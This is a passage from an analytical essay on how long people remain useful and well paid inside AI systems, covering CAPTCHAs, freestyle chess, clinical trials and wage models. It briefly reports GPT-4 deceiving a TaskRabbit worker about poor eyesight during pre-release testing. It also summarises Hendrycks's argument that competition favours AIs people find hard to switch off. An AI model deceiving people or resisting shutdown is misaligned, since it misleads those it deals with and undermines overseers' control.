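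The transcription of house numbers in Google's Street View photographs is a well-documented case of work passing from people to a machine. Hired operators had been typing in the numbers with about 98 per cent accuracy. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) describe in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* how they trained a neural network on tens of millions of transcribed numbers. An operations team in India, credited in the acknowledgements, did the labelling. The network matched the operators' accuracy on 89 per cent of the pictures and gave low confidence scores to the rest, which Google could leave out or send to people. In less than an hour, it could read every house number Google had photographed in France.

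A similar network read reCAPTCHA's hardest distorted text with 99.8 per cent accuracy. By then the service was already changing its puzzles. According to the news site Verdict, reCAPTCHA began showing visitors door numbers from Street View in 2012 and asking them to pick out objects such as street signs and shopfronts in 2014, and their answers helped to train Google's systems.

The picture puzzles lasted longer. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) measured people's accuracy on them at about 81 per cent and concluded, from published attacks, that programs could beat people on both speed and accuracy. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer solved all of them with image-recognition software. They put earlier programs at only 68 to 71 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 conclusion, but their own result makes the exact date when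 programs overtook people unimportant. They also found that reCAPTCHA relied heavily on visitors' cookies and browsing history to decide whether they were human, so the puzzle itself did little to distinguish people from programs.

Reading distorted words remained a human job for about five years after von Ahn's team published their paper, and picking out street signs remained one for about ten years after Google introduced the puzzles. The job of spotting targets while wearing an EEG cap, from the military experiment described earlier, lasted less time.

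### Chess players with computers

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together on equal terms. In freestyle chess, a player may use any help, including several computers and other people. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two American amateurs beat a team led by a grandmaster in the final. The amateurs had club-level ratings of 1685 and 1398 and ran four chess programs on three ordinary computers.

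Human help clearly mattered that year. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* concluded that this combination was much stronger than far better hardware alone. The only machine to reach the quarter-finals without human help lost badly to a grandmaster using a weaker machine.

Two years later the gap was narrower. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage. People still won the final, and Nickel, in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, gave much of the credit to the openings they had chosen. The winning team's leader, Vasik Rajlich, had also written Rybka, a leading chess program, so his win is weak evidence of what an ordinary player could add.

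In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan later used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves in 850 performances from the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 and in about as many by computers alone. Even in its best years, the human advantage depended on how it was measured. Ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, 85 of the best 100 performances came from freestyle players. Ranked by the average size of their errors, freestyle players did slightly worse than the computers.

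The tournaments dwindled after 2008. In a forum post, Ozymandias (2019) counted only three sponsored events worth mentioning in the following decade. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that the English player Anson Williams was leading one of them after 18 of 29 rounds. Good human players had therefore not yet become a handicap.

Correspondence chess should suit people best, because they have days to think about a move and delay does them almost no harm. Big margins used to be normal. In the essay *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a veteran player recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship three points ahead of the field. According to a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, nobody except the player in last place won or lost more than two games in the 32nd championship, which ended in October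 2022, and all the top players use engines.

Edwards still saw a role for himself, describing his contribution in American Chess Magazine (2023) as an effective interface between human reasoning and computing power. His long-range planning still had some value with White, when he chose positions with fixed pawns and room for long manoeuvres, even if the engine rated them as level. He warned that playing his favourite opening with Black, the Kan Sicilian, would risk a loss. His opponents had engines too, so his title shows that he used one better than they did, but not whether he improved on an engine playing alone.

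Organisers of correspondence chess now struggle to produce a winner at all. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) describes a scoring system that splits the points 3–1 when a drawn game ends with one side ahead in material. The veteran's essay calls correspondence chess "the canary in the coal mine" for other fields. The game may be a good guide to the order of events, but unlike a company's decisions about which customers to lend to, chess has fixed rules and an exact result, and a program can improve by playing itself millions of times.

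### Teams in offices and clinics

The broadest evidence on decisions that people and AI make together comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compared each human-machine team with whichever partner did better alone. On average the teams did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect, but they did better than people working without AI.

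Adding the machine helped when people were better than it at the task, but when the machine was better, the team did worse than the machine alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the machine 73 per cent, but together they scored 69 per cent, four points below the machine alone. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent and the machine 73 per cent, and together they scored 90 per cent, which was 17 points above the machine alone.

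Teams showed a loss when they chose among given options and an apparent gain when they created something, such as a text or an image. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most of the experiments also used systems much weaker than today's, so the averages are out of date. The underlying pattern probably still holds, because overruling a better partner tends to make the result worse.

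The same problem occurs among skilled professionals in medicine. In a trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Half of the doctors had access to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the trial began. Their median score was 76 per cent, against 74 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, with a carefully written prompt, scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it. Many doctors had apparently used it like a search engine or disregarded its answers.

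In the same group's 2025 trial, 92 doctors described how they would manage patients, which involves weighing risks and preferences more. This time access to GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 points. But GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so there was no clear sign that the doctors improved on its answers. Both trials used written cases, whereas a real patient has to be examined and may not mention an important symptom until somebody asks.

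The largest trial with real patients is MASAI, in which more than 100,000 Swedish women had breast screening. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read those with low scores while two read those with high scores. This cut the reading work by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings, which screening most needs to prevent, were no more common in the AI group. Most scans therefore did not need a second radiologist, but the trial cannot measure what the remaining one adds, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

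Office work may lose people in the same order. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Once a worker had AI, adding a human partner barely raised the average, although pairs with AI produced more of the very best ideas.

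People can also become less useful by practising less. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found such growths fell from 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, a worker like the one in the table would correct a smaller share of the machine's mistakes each year, while the machine would also make fewer mistakes.

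### What AI companies report about their own research

People are hard to replace in AI research because its problems are new and good results are difficult to recognise. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that its model Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

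That same month OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

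Both figures are self-reported, and they measure different things. Neither shows how much the people added, which would require running the same work without them. OpenAI's figure comes closer, since a task that needed intervention would presumably have failed or gone worse without it. By that measure, researchers are still very useful.

But it counts tasks, not minutes. A researcher who steps in for 20 minutes during a six-hour task could in principle look after 18 such tasks at once. The delay may matter more than the time she spends. If an agent gets stuck at midnight and nobody arrives until nine, it loses nine hours, which is longer than the task itself takes. That gives a company a reason to hire night staff and a stronger reason to build an agent that doesn't get stuck.

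### Machines that hire people

Software can hire a person for a step that it cannot do. When researchers tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to have poor eyesight, with the researchers assisting in the exchange. Eighteen months later, Plesner and colleagues' software solved picture CAPTCHAs like this without human help. People should stay useful longer for tasks that need a body, because a robot that replaces them has to be built, delivered and maintained.

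RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is a marketplace where people list their skills, location and hourly rate, and AI agents can search the listings and book them. The jobs on offer included collecting parcels, taking photographs and attending events. In an essay quoted by the education historian Ravitch, Julian Vasquez Heilig treats sites of this kind as the start of a new labour market in which AI systems set the tasks and the prices. Vasquez Heilig says this is "already happening" but doesn't give the number of jobs done.

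The site claimed tens of thousands of sign-ups within days and hundreds of thousands within weeks, but signing up is free and doesn't show that anyone wants the labour. Reece Rogers, a journalist at *Wired*, put himself up for hire, earned nothing, and found that several of the tasks were publicity for AI start-ups.

Posted jobs are better evidence of demand. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found that 99 of the 303 jobs it examined came through the channels that software uses. The rest came through the ordinary website, so people probably posted most of them. Even the 99 are only offers, and the independent evidence of completed jobs is mostly anecdotal. In one case, an agent reportedly paid a man to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid him to hold it.

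When an agent has a real errand, a person's marginal contribution is easy to see. An agent that needs a parcel from a post office can't collect it alone, so the person who does contributes the whole value of having it. It is unclear how many such errands agents will have, and there was little sign of a large number in RentAHuman's first weeks.

### New tasks for old ones

Doing tasks for software is a new kind of work, and many economists expect new kinds of work to keep appearing. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor and colleagues, estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. On this view, following one task until a machine can do it is the wrong way to judge how long people stay useful, because the worker will have moved on to another. Website visitors solving Luis von Ahn's reCAPTCHA puzzles, for example, moved from faded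 words to door numbers and then to shopfronts.

How much work people have inside a machine system depends on how fast new tasks arrive and how long each one lasts before machines learn it. If tasks arrive at a steady rate, the number open to people at any time is that rate multiplied by how long each task lasts. Ten new tasks a year that each last six years keep 60 open at once. If machines learn each task within six months, the same ten a year keep only five open, and tasks would have to arrive twelve times as fast to keep 60 open. People also need time to learn each task, and a month's training takes up a sixth of a six-month task.

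For most of the twentieth century, new tasks usually went to people because engineers had to design a machine for each one. A general-purpose AI model can attempt a new task on the day the task appears. The training of such models shows how soon a machine can take over a task from people. In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Before the end of that year, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model working from written principles took over the ranking of answers for harmlessness.

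People kept a role in this work. Anthropic's method still used human rankings for helpfulness, and AI companies have since hired doctors, lawyers and mathematicians to write harder problems and grade the answers. But the new tasks need rarer skills, so they often go to different people from those who lost the old ones. Similarly, Autor and his colleagues' figure shows that the economy as a whole produced new work over 78 years, but it doesn't show that a particular worker, or people working inside machine systems, will get any. Comparative advantage might still give a worker something to do after machines surpass her at everything, but that depends on what the work pays.

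People should stay useful longest in tasks that depend on their own preferences. Others will eventually notice if someone keeps mislabelling photographs, but a machine's prediction of whether a person finds a chair comfortable or a joke funny has to be checked against that person's own reaction. Models can learn to predict even these reactions. A company would then need the person only to find out whether their tastes have changed, which it could do with a few questions a week.

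## What the work would pay

A worker can be worse than a machine at everything and still have something useful to do. This follows from the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do it than another producer would, even if the other producer does the task better. A company can use the principle to divide its work between people and machines, but it doesn't guarantee that the people will earn enough to live on.

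### One twentieth of an accelerator

Suppose an accelerator can write 100 reports or do 20 inspections in an hour, while the connected worker can do one of either. The accelerator is far better at both, but each inspection it does displaces five reports, while each inspection she does displaces only one. She should therefore inspect and leave the reports to the machine.

The company gains from this division because her inspection frees three minutes of machine time, enough for five more reports, whereas she would have added only one by writing. But the company can also rent those three minutes. At $3 an accelerator-hour, which is within the range of current rents, they cost 15 cents, so the company will not pay her more than that for the hour. At $300 an accelerator-hour, it would pay her up to $15 for the same work.

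In general, if a person produces h units an hour and an accelerator that rents for r produces m units:

wage ceiling = r × h ÷ m

She should do the task with the largest h ÷ m, which here is inspections, at one twentieth against one hundredth for reports. Her actual wage can be lower than the ceiling if many people compete for the same inspections or if customers don't value an inspection at 15 cents. The company also has to deduct the cost of connecting her. If the implant and its upkeep cost $2 per hour of use, the company would lose money on her at the lower rent even if she worked for free.

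She can live on her wage only if the ceiling is at least as high as s, her cost of living for each hour worked:

r × h ÷ m ≥ s

The American poverty guideline works out to $7.83 per working hour, so an accelerator-hour would have to rent for at least $157 before an American could support herself by doing inspections. The World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day works out to about 55 cents per hour over the same 2,000-hour year, so a rent of about $11 would be enough to reach that line. If the rent stayed at $3, the American would need a task in which an hour of her work replaced more than two and a half accelerator-hours.

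The ceiling is also likely to fall. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that the computation AI chips provide per dollar doubles about every two years, and that the efficiency of algorithms doubles at least once a year. If both trends applied to inspections, the ceiling would fall by a factor of almost three each year, from $15 to 15 cents in about four and a half years. The cost of living might fall too, since cheap machine labour makes many goods cheaper, but it would do less to lower the price of anything that depends on scarce land.

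None of this contradicts comparative advantage. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* accepts that some human work will stay valuable, but points out that workers can't infer from this what they will earn, how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains.

### Why pay would follow the cost of compute

The same ceiling appears in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), in which the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models a whole economy. He assumes that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, or compute. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

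Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods and advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests it may include crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges. He concludes that machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves.

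Machines would have to do some of the inspections, even though comparative advantage might suggest leaving them all to people forever. Suppose the economy needs one inspection for every five reports. The supply of accelerators grows and the number of people does not, so people alone would soon fall behind, and some accelerators would have to switch to inspecting. Customers would then have no reason to pay more for a person's inspection than for a machine's, so wages would settle at the cost of the compute that would do the same work.

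The ceiling on pay applies to supplementary work too. If a potter earned more than the cost of the compute needed to replace him, somebody would replace him. He keeps his job because he is cheaper than the machine, so the fact that a job survives doesn't show that it pays well.

Restrepo also calculates labour's share of total income by dividing the compute that could replace people by all the compute in the economy, human and machine. Eight billion people at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the bottom of his range, come to 8 × 10²⁴. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹, so people still supply nearly all of the total. Labour's share could be at most half once computers reached 8 × 10²⁴, and at most about 1 per cent at a hundred times that. Restrepo cites an estimate that they could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

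Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI, even with workers' share of income close to zero. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced everything in the old way, they would earn their old wages. In a competitive economy every worker is already where she adds the most, so the group must be earning at least that much outside the zone. The argument covers workers as a group, and some of them could still lose heavily. It also assumes that they need nothing scarce except compute and skill. If the zone has to bid against data centres for land and energy, its people may no longer be able to live as they did. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, which would mainly help workers who own land.

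The path to this outcome depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, machines take over each task gradually and wages change smoothly. If the limit is algorithms, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as a method works. A worker with the last skill that machines lack can then earn a large premium for years and lose it suddenly. If the connected worker's judgement is that skill, a high wage today is weak evidence that she will earn as much next year.

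### Scenarios in which wages collapse or recover

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the computation a machine needs to do them and assumes that machines take over those that need the least first. Automation then raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks still left to people, but it also lowers wages by pushing more people into those tasks.

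Which effect is larger depends on the amount of capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. Workers earn more than the machines that could replace them as long as the automated share of tasks is below K ÷ (K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or 91 per cent. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this ratio, wages rise steeply until machines do about 80 per cent of the tasks. They start to fall at around 83 per cent automation and lose about 85 per cent of their value. Automation in such an economy could raise workers' pay for decades right up until the fall.

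Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios and then add a scarce resource, such as land or minerals, to the mildest one:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise for ever, roughly in step with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
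| AGI in 5 years | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |
| Business as usual with a scarce resource | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Peak after about 10 years and lose their premium over machines after 25 |

In the burst scenario, wages recover because the economy eventually builds enough capital to make people scarce again. That can happen only while there are still tasks that machines cannot do. The last row is more worrying, because people always have such tasks and their labour still loses value. The scarce resource stops capital from growing fast enough to prevent that loss.

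A collapse here means that wages fall to what a machine would earn for the same work, which is above zero. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.40 units to 0.50, a loss of almost two thirds. This is compatible with Restrepo's claim that total wages rise, because the two comparisons have different starting points. Workers in Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with plenty of machines that make their labour more valuable, and they lose that benefit, while Restrepo's workers begin with no compute and so have no such benefit to lose. Somebody employed today is closer to the workers in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

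Society could also decide to keep some jobs human. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of them, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. The connected worker's job would be hard to include, since nobody sees or values the human part of a computation.

### How much an hour of compute is worth

The most pessimistic forecast is in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Matthew Barnett (2025) guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling that low within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

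His argument treats AGIs as extra workers and uses a standard formula for output:

output = A × labourᵃ × capitalᵇ × landᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

A is the level of technology, and the exponents set how much each input matters. In this example, they are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AGI multiplies the labour supply by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls to 6 per cent of its old level, because a thousand times as many workers share the same factories and land. If capital also grows by a factor of 1,000, the wage still halves, because the amount of land is the same. Technology would have to double to restore the old wage.

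It might well do more than that for a while, and Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. But he doubts that technology can improve for ever. Growth of only 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, the scarcity of land and energy would again limit wages, as it did before the Industrial Revolution.

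In farming societies, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people died and workers became scarcer. That floor disappears if AGIs can replace the people who die. The lowest sustainable wage is then the running cost of an AGI. Electricity for an accelerator costs about seven cents an hour. If competition ever pushed rents down to the cost of electricity, the connected worker would earn at most one twentieth of that, or about a third of a cent an hour.

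In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) draws a much more hopeful conclusion from the same principle of comparative advantage. He imagines that a unit of compute can provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour's appointment, while a human doctor provides only $200 worth. The same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it on the patient would waste $1,000, so it should do the engineering and the human should see the patient. Smith argues that as society gets richer, it will find ever more valuable uses for AI and pay people generously to do the remaining work.

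The example works only while the engineering is worth that much. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that the price of a unit falls to $500. A patient who buys the AI appointment gets $1,000 of care and is $500 better off. The human appointment leaves her at most $200 better off, even if the doctor charges nothing. She will choose the AI, and the doctor can't compete at any wage. He will still have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but it may not be medicine.

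Smith replies that compute will not become cheap in this sense, because greater wealth raises the demand for it without limit. That is possible, but more demand raises the price only if supply grows more slowly. The price of computation has fallen for decades while the world has bought more of it. This record isn't conclusive, because past computers could do only a few of the jobs that people do, but it doesn't support the idea that greater wealth makes compute expensive. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, objects more generally that the principle depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of very powerful AI.

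In his 2026 repost, Smith sets stricter conditions than his title suggests. He explains that people keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chip factories would do this, and he notes that the cost of one doubles about every four years. A shortage of energy would limit people too, because they also need energy and the owners of AI could outbid them for it. He therefore favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can use.

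These writers mostly agree that a machine able to do a person's work caps her wage. They disagree about what an hour of compute will be worth when there is a great deal of it. For Restrepo, output grows in step with compute, so each unit keeps its value. Barnett adds fixed supplies of land and energy, so the value falls. Smith expects it to rise because chips will stay scarce and their uses will multiply. The connected worker's standard of living depends on that value, and on Barnett's assumption she eventually cannot earn enough to feed herself.

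### When no machine can finish the job alone

So far, the machine has been able to do the whole job by itself. If it can't, plentiful compute has the opposite effect. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) shows this with a model adapted from *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023). In the model, each job is a problem worth one unit if solved. A person or machine with knowledge of 0.8 solves 80 per cent of the problems it meets, and can pass the rest to someone who knows more.

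Suppose there is more compute than there are problems, so some of it sits idle and its price drops to zero. If the AI can work alone and has a knowledge level of 0.8, a person at 0.6 is out of work, because the AI does better for free. People above 0.8 can still handle what the AI fails to solve. Most of the income goes to whoever owns the problems, such as a company with a large customer base.

Now suppose every problem needs a human act, such as a signature, a physical examination or taking the blame. Compute is still free, but human time is the bottleneck, so all the income goes to labour. Wages also become more equal, because with a very capable AI, a brilliant person solves only slightly more problems than an ordinary one.

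Garicano's example is radiology, where demand for radiologists and their wages are at record highs. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and a year later software was beating them on some benchmarks. But real patients vary more than test images do, and liability questions keep a person in the process.

This is the best case for the connected worker, but it depends on there being more problems than people can attend to. If the law requires a human to approve each of a company's decisions and each approval takes one minute, a thousand workers on eight-hour shifts can approve 480,000 decisions a day. If the company makes only 100,000, it needs 209 workers, and the others will compete for those jobs and push the wage down. Requiring a human to do a task keeps somebody employed, but it makes labour expensive only when there are too few people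 to do it.

Ide and Talamàs find that AI restricted to giving advice helps the least knowledgeable workers most, while AI that can work alone mainly helps the most knowledgeable. But they also find that total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a company would have a good deal to gain from finding a way to remove the human act.

### Human hands before there are enough robots

AI systems may face a shortage of physical labour long before they face a shortage of intelligence. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking first, because mental tasks are less varied than physical ones, leave more data to learn from and avoid the complications of the physical world. Even a perfect robot would then take years to produce in millions, whereas a company can run millions of copies of a trained AI at once. Until there were enough robots, AI would direct human labourers through phones with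 cameras and microphones, watching what they do, advising each of them and coordinating whole factories. This is the job of the worker with the earpiece, and her labour would be scarce during this period, while the connected worker's thinking would not.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, better organisation would triple output again, and the number of manual workers could double as office workers who had lost their jobs moved into manual work. They present these figures as rough. The estimate relies on differences between average and top performers today, and it is far from certain that software can turn average performers into top ones by giving them instructions.

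If output rose tenfold, pay would not necessarily rise as much. Davidson and Hadshar think wages for physical work might rise in this phase, but they are less sure of this if millions of former office workers start doing it too. They also expect pay to become more equal, because people who follow the same instructions are easier to replace with one another. An experienced builder could therefore lose the extra pay he now earns for knowing what to do.

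The price of robots eventually sets a ceiling on pay for this work too. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts for 20,000 hours and works half as fast as a person. It costs $5 an hour before electricity and repairs, so replacing an hour of a person's work takes two robot-hours and costs $10. Davidson and Hadshar cite an estimate that robot costs have recently been falling by 40 per cent a year. If that continued, the $10 ceiling would fall to 78 cents after five years.

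How long the phase lasts depends on how quickly factories can produce robots. If the world had a million robots that could each do one person's work and needed a billion, their number would have to double ten times. The number of robots last took six years to double, and at that rate the phase would last sixty years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively suggest that robots building robots could double their number in about a year with current physical technology, and that the growth rate would itself double after every one to five doublings. The expansion would then take 2 to 7.5 years. It would start only once engineers had a robot good enough to copy, which could take much longer than the expansion.

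### Copied minds and unwanted horses

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, imagines an economy of "ems", software emulations of particular human brains that employers can copy. If an em lawyer costs $2 an hour to run and lawyers charge $40, people will keep making copies until the price of legal work falls close to $2. Ems therefore earn about what it costs to keep them running, however talented they are. Ordinary people cannot compete at such wages, so Hanson expects most of them to live on what they own.

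Hanson's result depends on unrestricted copying. If the law limited the number of copies, or the lawyer controlled them and released only a few, their pay could stay well above their running costs. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, but a model trained on the connected worker's answers would push her wage down in the same way.

People who fear this future often compare human workers to horses. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses never lost their comparative advantage, since they could still pull things. Smith's explanation for the decline is that once motor vehicles arrived, people had more profitable uses for the urban land and human care that horses required. A horse's work was worth less than that land and care, which is another form of the subsistence condition.

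Garicano thinks that people would lose their work as horses did only if AI could work without human help, compute exceeded the supply of suitable problems, and new problems were expensive to create. A new problem, for him, is any practical need that somebody has specified, supplied with data and made safe to pay for. If creating one costs 0.3 and an AI working alone can expect to earn 0.8 from it, companies keep adding problems until all the compute is in use. Compute then rents for the difference, 0.5, and people earn something for the compute they save. If creating a problem costs 0.9, companies add none, compute is free, and people who know less than the AI have no work. Garicano's result guarantees only that wages are above zero, so a wage of 15 cents would be consistent with it.

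A more important difference between people and horses is that people can have an income without selling their labour. They can buy shares in the companies whose machines replace them, inherit a house or collect a pension, whereas a horse's owner decides whether to feed it. People also have governments, although whether those governments would still respond to people whose work nobody needs is a separate problem.

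### Living on something other than wages

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would make most people much better off even as their wages collapsed, because people also earn income from investments. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. They are still right to distinguish living standards from wages. An economy in which labour earns 1 per cent of the income can be rich, and whether its people are rich or destitute depends on who receives the other 99 per cent.

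At $3 an accelerator-hour, the connected worker can earn at most $300 in a year of 2,000 hours. The owner of one accelerator who rents it out for 8,000 hours a year takes in $24,000 before costs, or 80 times as much. If the rent rises to $300 an hour, her maximum is $30,000 and the owner takes in $2.4 million. The ratio is still 80 because her maximum wage and the owner's income both rise in proportion to the rent. The scarcity that Smith hopes will save the worker's job would therefore help the owners of compute far more than it would help her.

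A worker could avoid poverty by owning a share of the machines, but her job doesn't come with one, so she has to buy it while she still earns enough to save. Restrepo suggests governments could tax the owners of compute to pay for a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns.

Such an income would support her, but it wouldn't secure her job. If her dividends cover food and rent, she will probably stay at home rather than spend eight hours a day connected to a machine for 15 cents an hour. Without dividends, she couldn't survive on that wage, so she couldn't keep doing the work.

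## Whether competition keeps the human part or removes it

Even if the connected worker can live on her wage and her company is willing to keep paying it, the arrangement can fail if a competitor drops its human workers, grows faster and takes the company's customers. Among writers who apply evolutionary theory to this problem, some expect competition to remove the human part. Others think humans and AI could fuse into a single unit that competition would preserve, though perhaps not on terms people would choose.

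### Selection among companies

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in detail that competition removes the human part. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the members of a population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

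None of these conditions requires genes or parents. One of Hendrycks's examples is web browsers. Users moved from Internet Explorer to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design therefore spread into a rival's product.

Companies that use AI also meet the conditions for natural selection. One may have people check every decision, another one in a hundred, and a third none. Managers keep what worked last year and copy successful rivals, and profitable companies grow faster. If checking costs more than it saves, it becomes rarer, even if nobody intends to remove people. Hendrycks expects this to happen gradually, with overseers checking carefully at first and companies dropping the checks to save money after months or years without a correction.

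Hendrycks considers several reasons why AIs might go on working with people, and thinks each is temporary. Varied groups often decide better than uniform ones, so a person could help a team of machines by making different mistakes from theirs. He replies that adding toddlers to a jury of adults doesn't improve it. Partners may exchange favours, but only while each has something to offer. Cooperative groups may outcompete selfish ones, but a group of humans and AIs will outcompete a group of AIs only if the humans add value.

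All of these replies depend on his premise that AIs will eventually outperform people at essentially everything. While people still add value, competition protects them, as it did in the 2005 freestyle chess tournament, where players with computers knocked out the strongest computer playing alone. The argument therefore shows why one generous employer could not keep people in place for long after they stop being useful, but it doesn't show when that will happen.

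Hendrycks suggests making AIs depend on people by programming them to function properly only if humans are well. He calls this an "artificial imposition" and thinks it might help for a while, but he expects evolutionary pressure to eventually produce AIs that bypass it. If one company in a hundred removes the requirement and saves money, the other ninety-nine have a reason to copy it. Merging with machines is described similarly in an exchange on the online forum LessWrong, as an unstable state because the organic parts underperform and selection removes them.

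Hendrycks also expects selection to favour AIs that people find hard to switch off, for instance because an operator relies on one for income or basic needs. An AI that needs people is at a disadvantage. Competition could therefore leave the connected worker dependent on the company long after it stopped needing her.

### Shedding what the environment supplies

The AI safety writer Kaj Sotala illustrates the same process with an experiment. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the RNA of a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the raw materials for new copies. They repeatedly moved a small sample into a fresh tube and shortened the time available for copying, so the molecules that were copied fastest left the most descendants. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length and the enzyme copied it much faster. The RNA could no longer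 infect bacteria, which the virus must do to survive in nature.

The virus had needed its lost genes to build a shell and enter a cell. In the tube, the experimenters did everything those genes had been for, so carrying them only slowed the copying. A company may employ people to reassure human customers, but if its customers are mostly other companies' AIs, those employees, like the lost genes, slow it down while serving little purpose.

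But 17 per cent of the RNA remained, including the parts the enzyme had to recognise to start copying. A human role could survive in the same way if the system could not run or spread without it. A legal owner or a paying customer might have such a role. Someone who supplies neural activity would have one only if nothing else could replace that activity. Spiegelman's team also chose to select for fast copying. If they had kept only molecules that could still infect bacteria, the infection genes would have survived.

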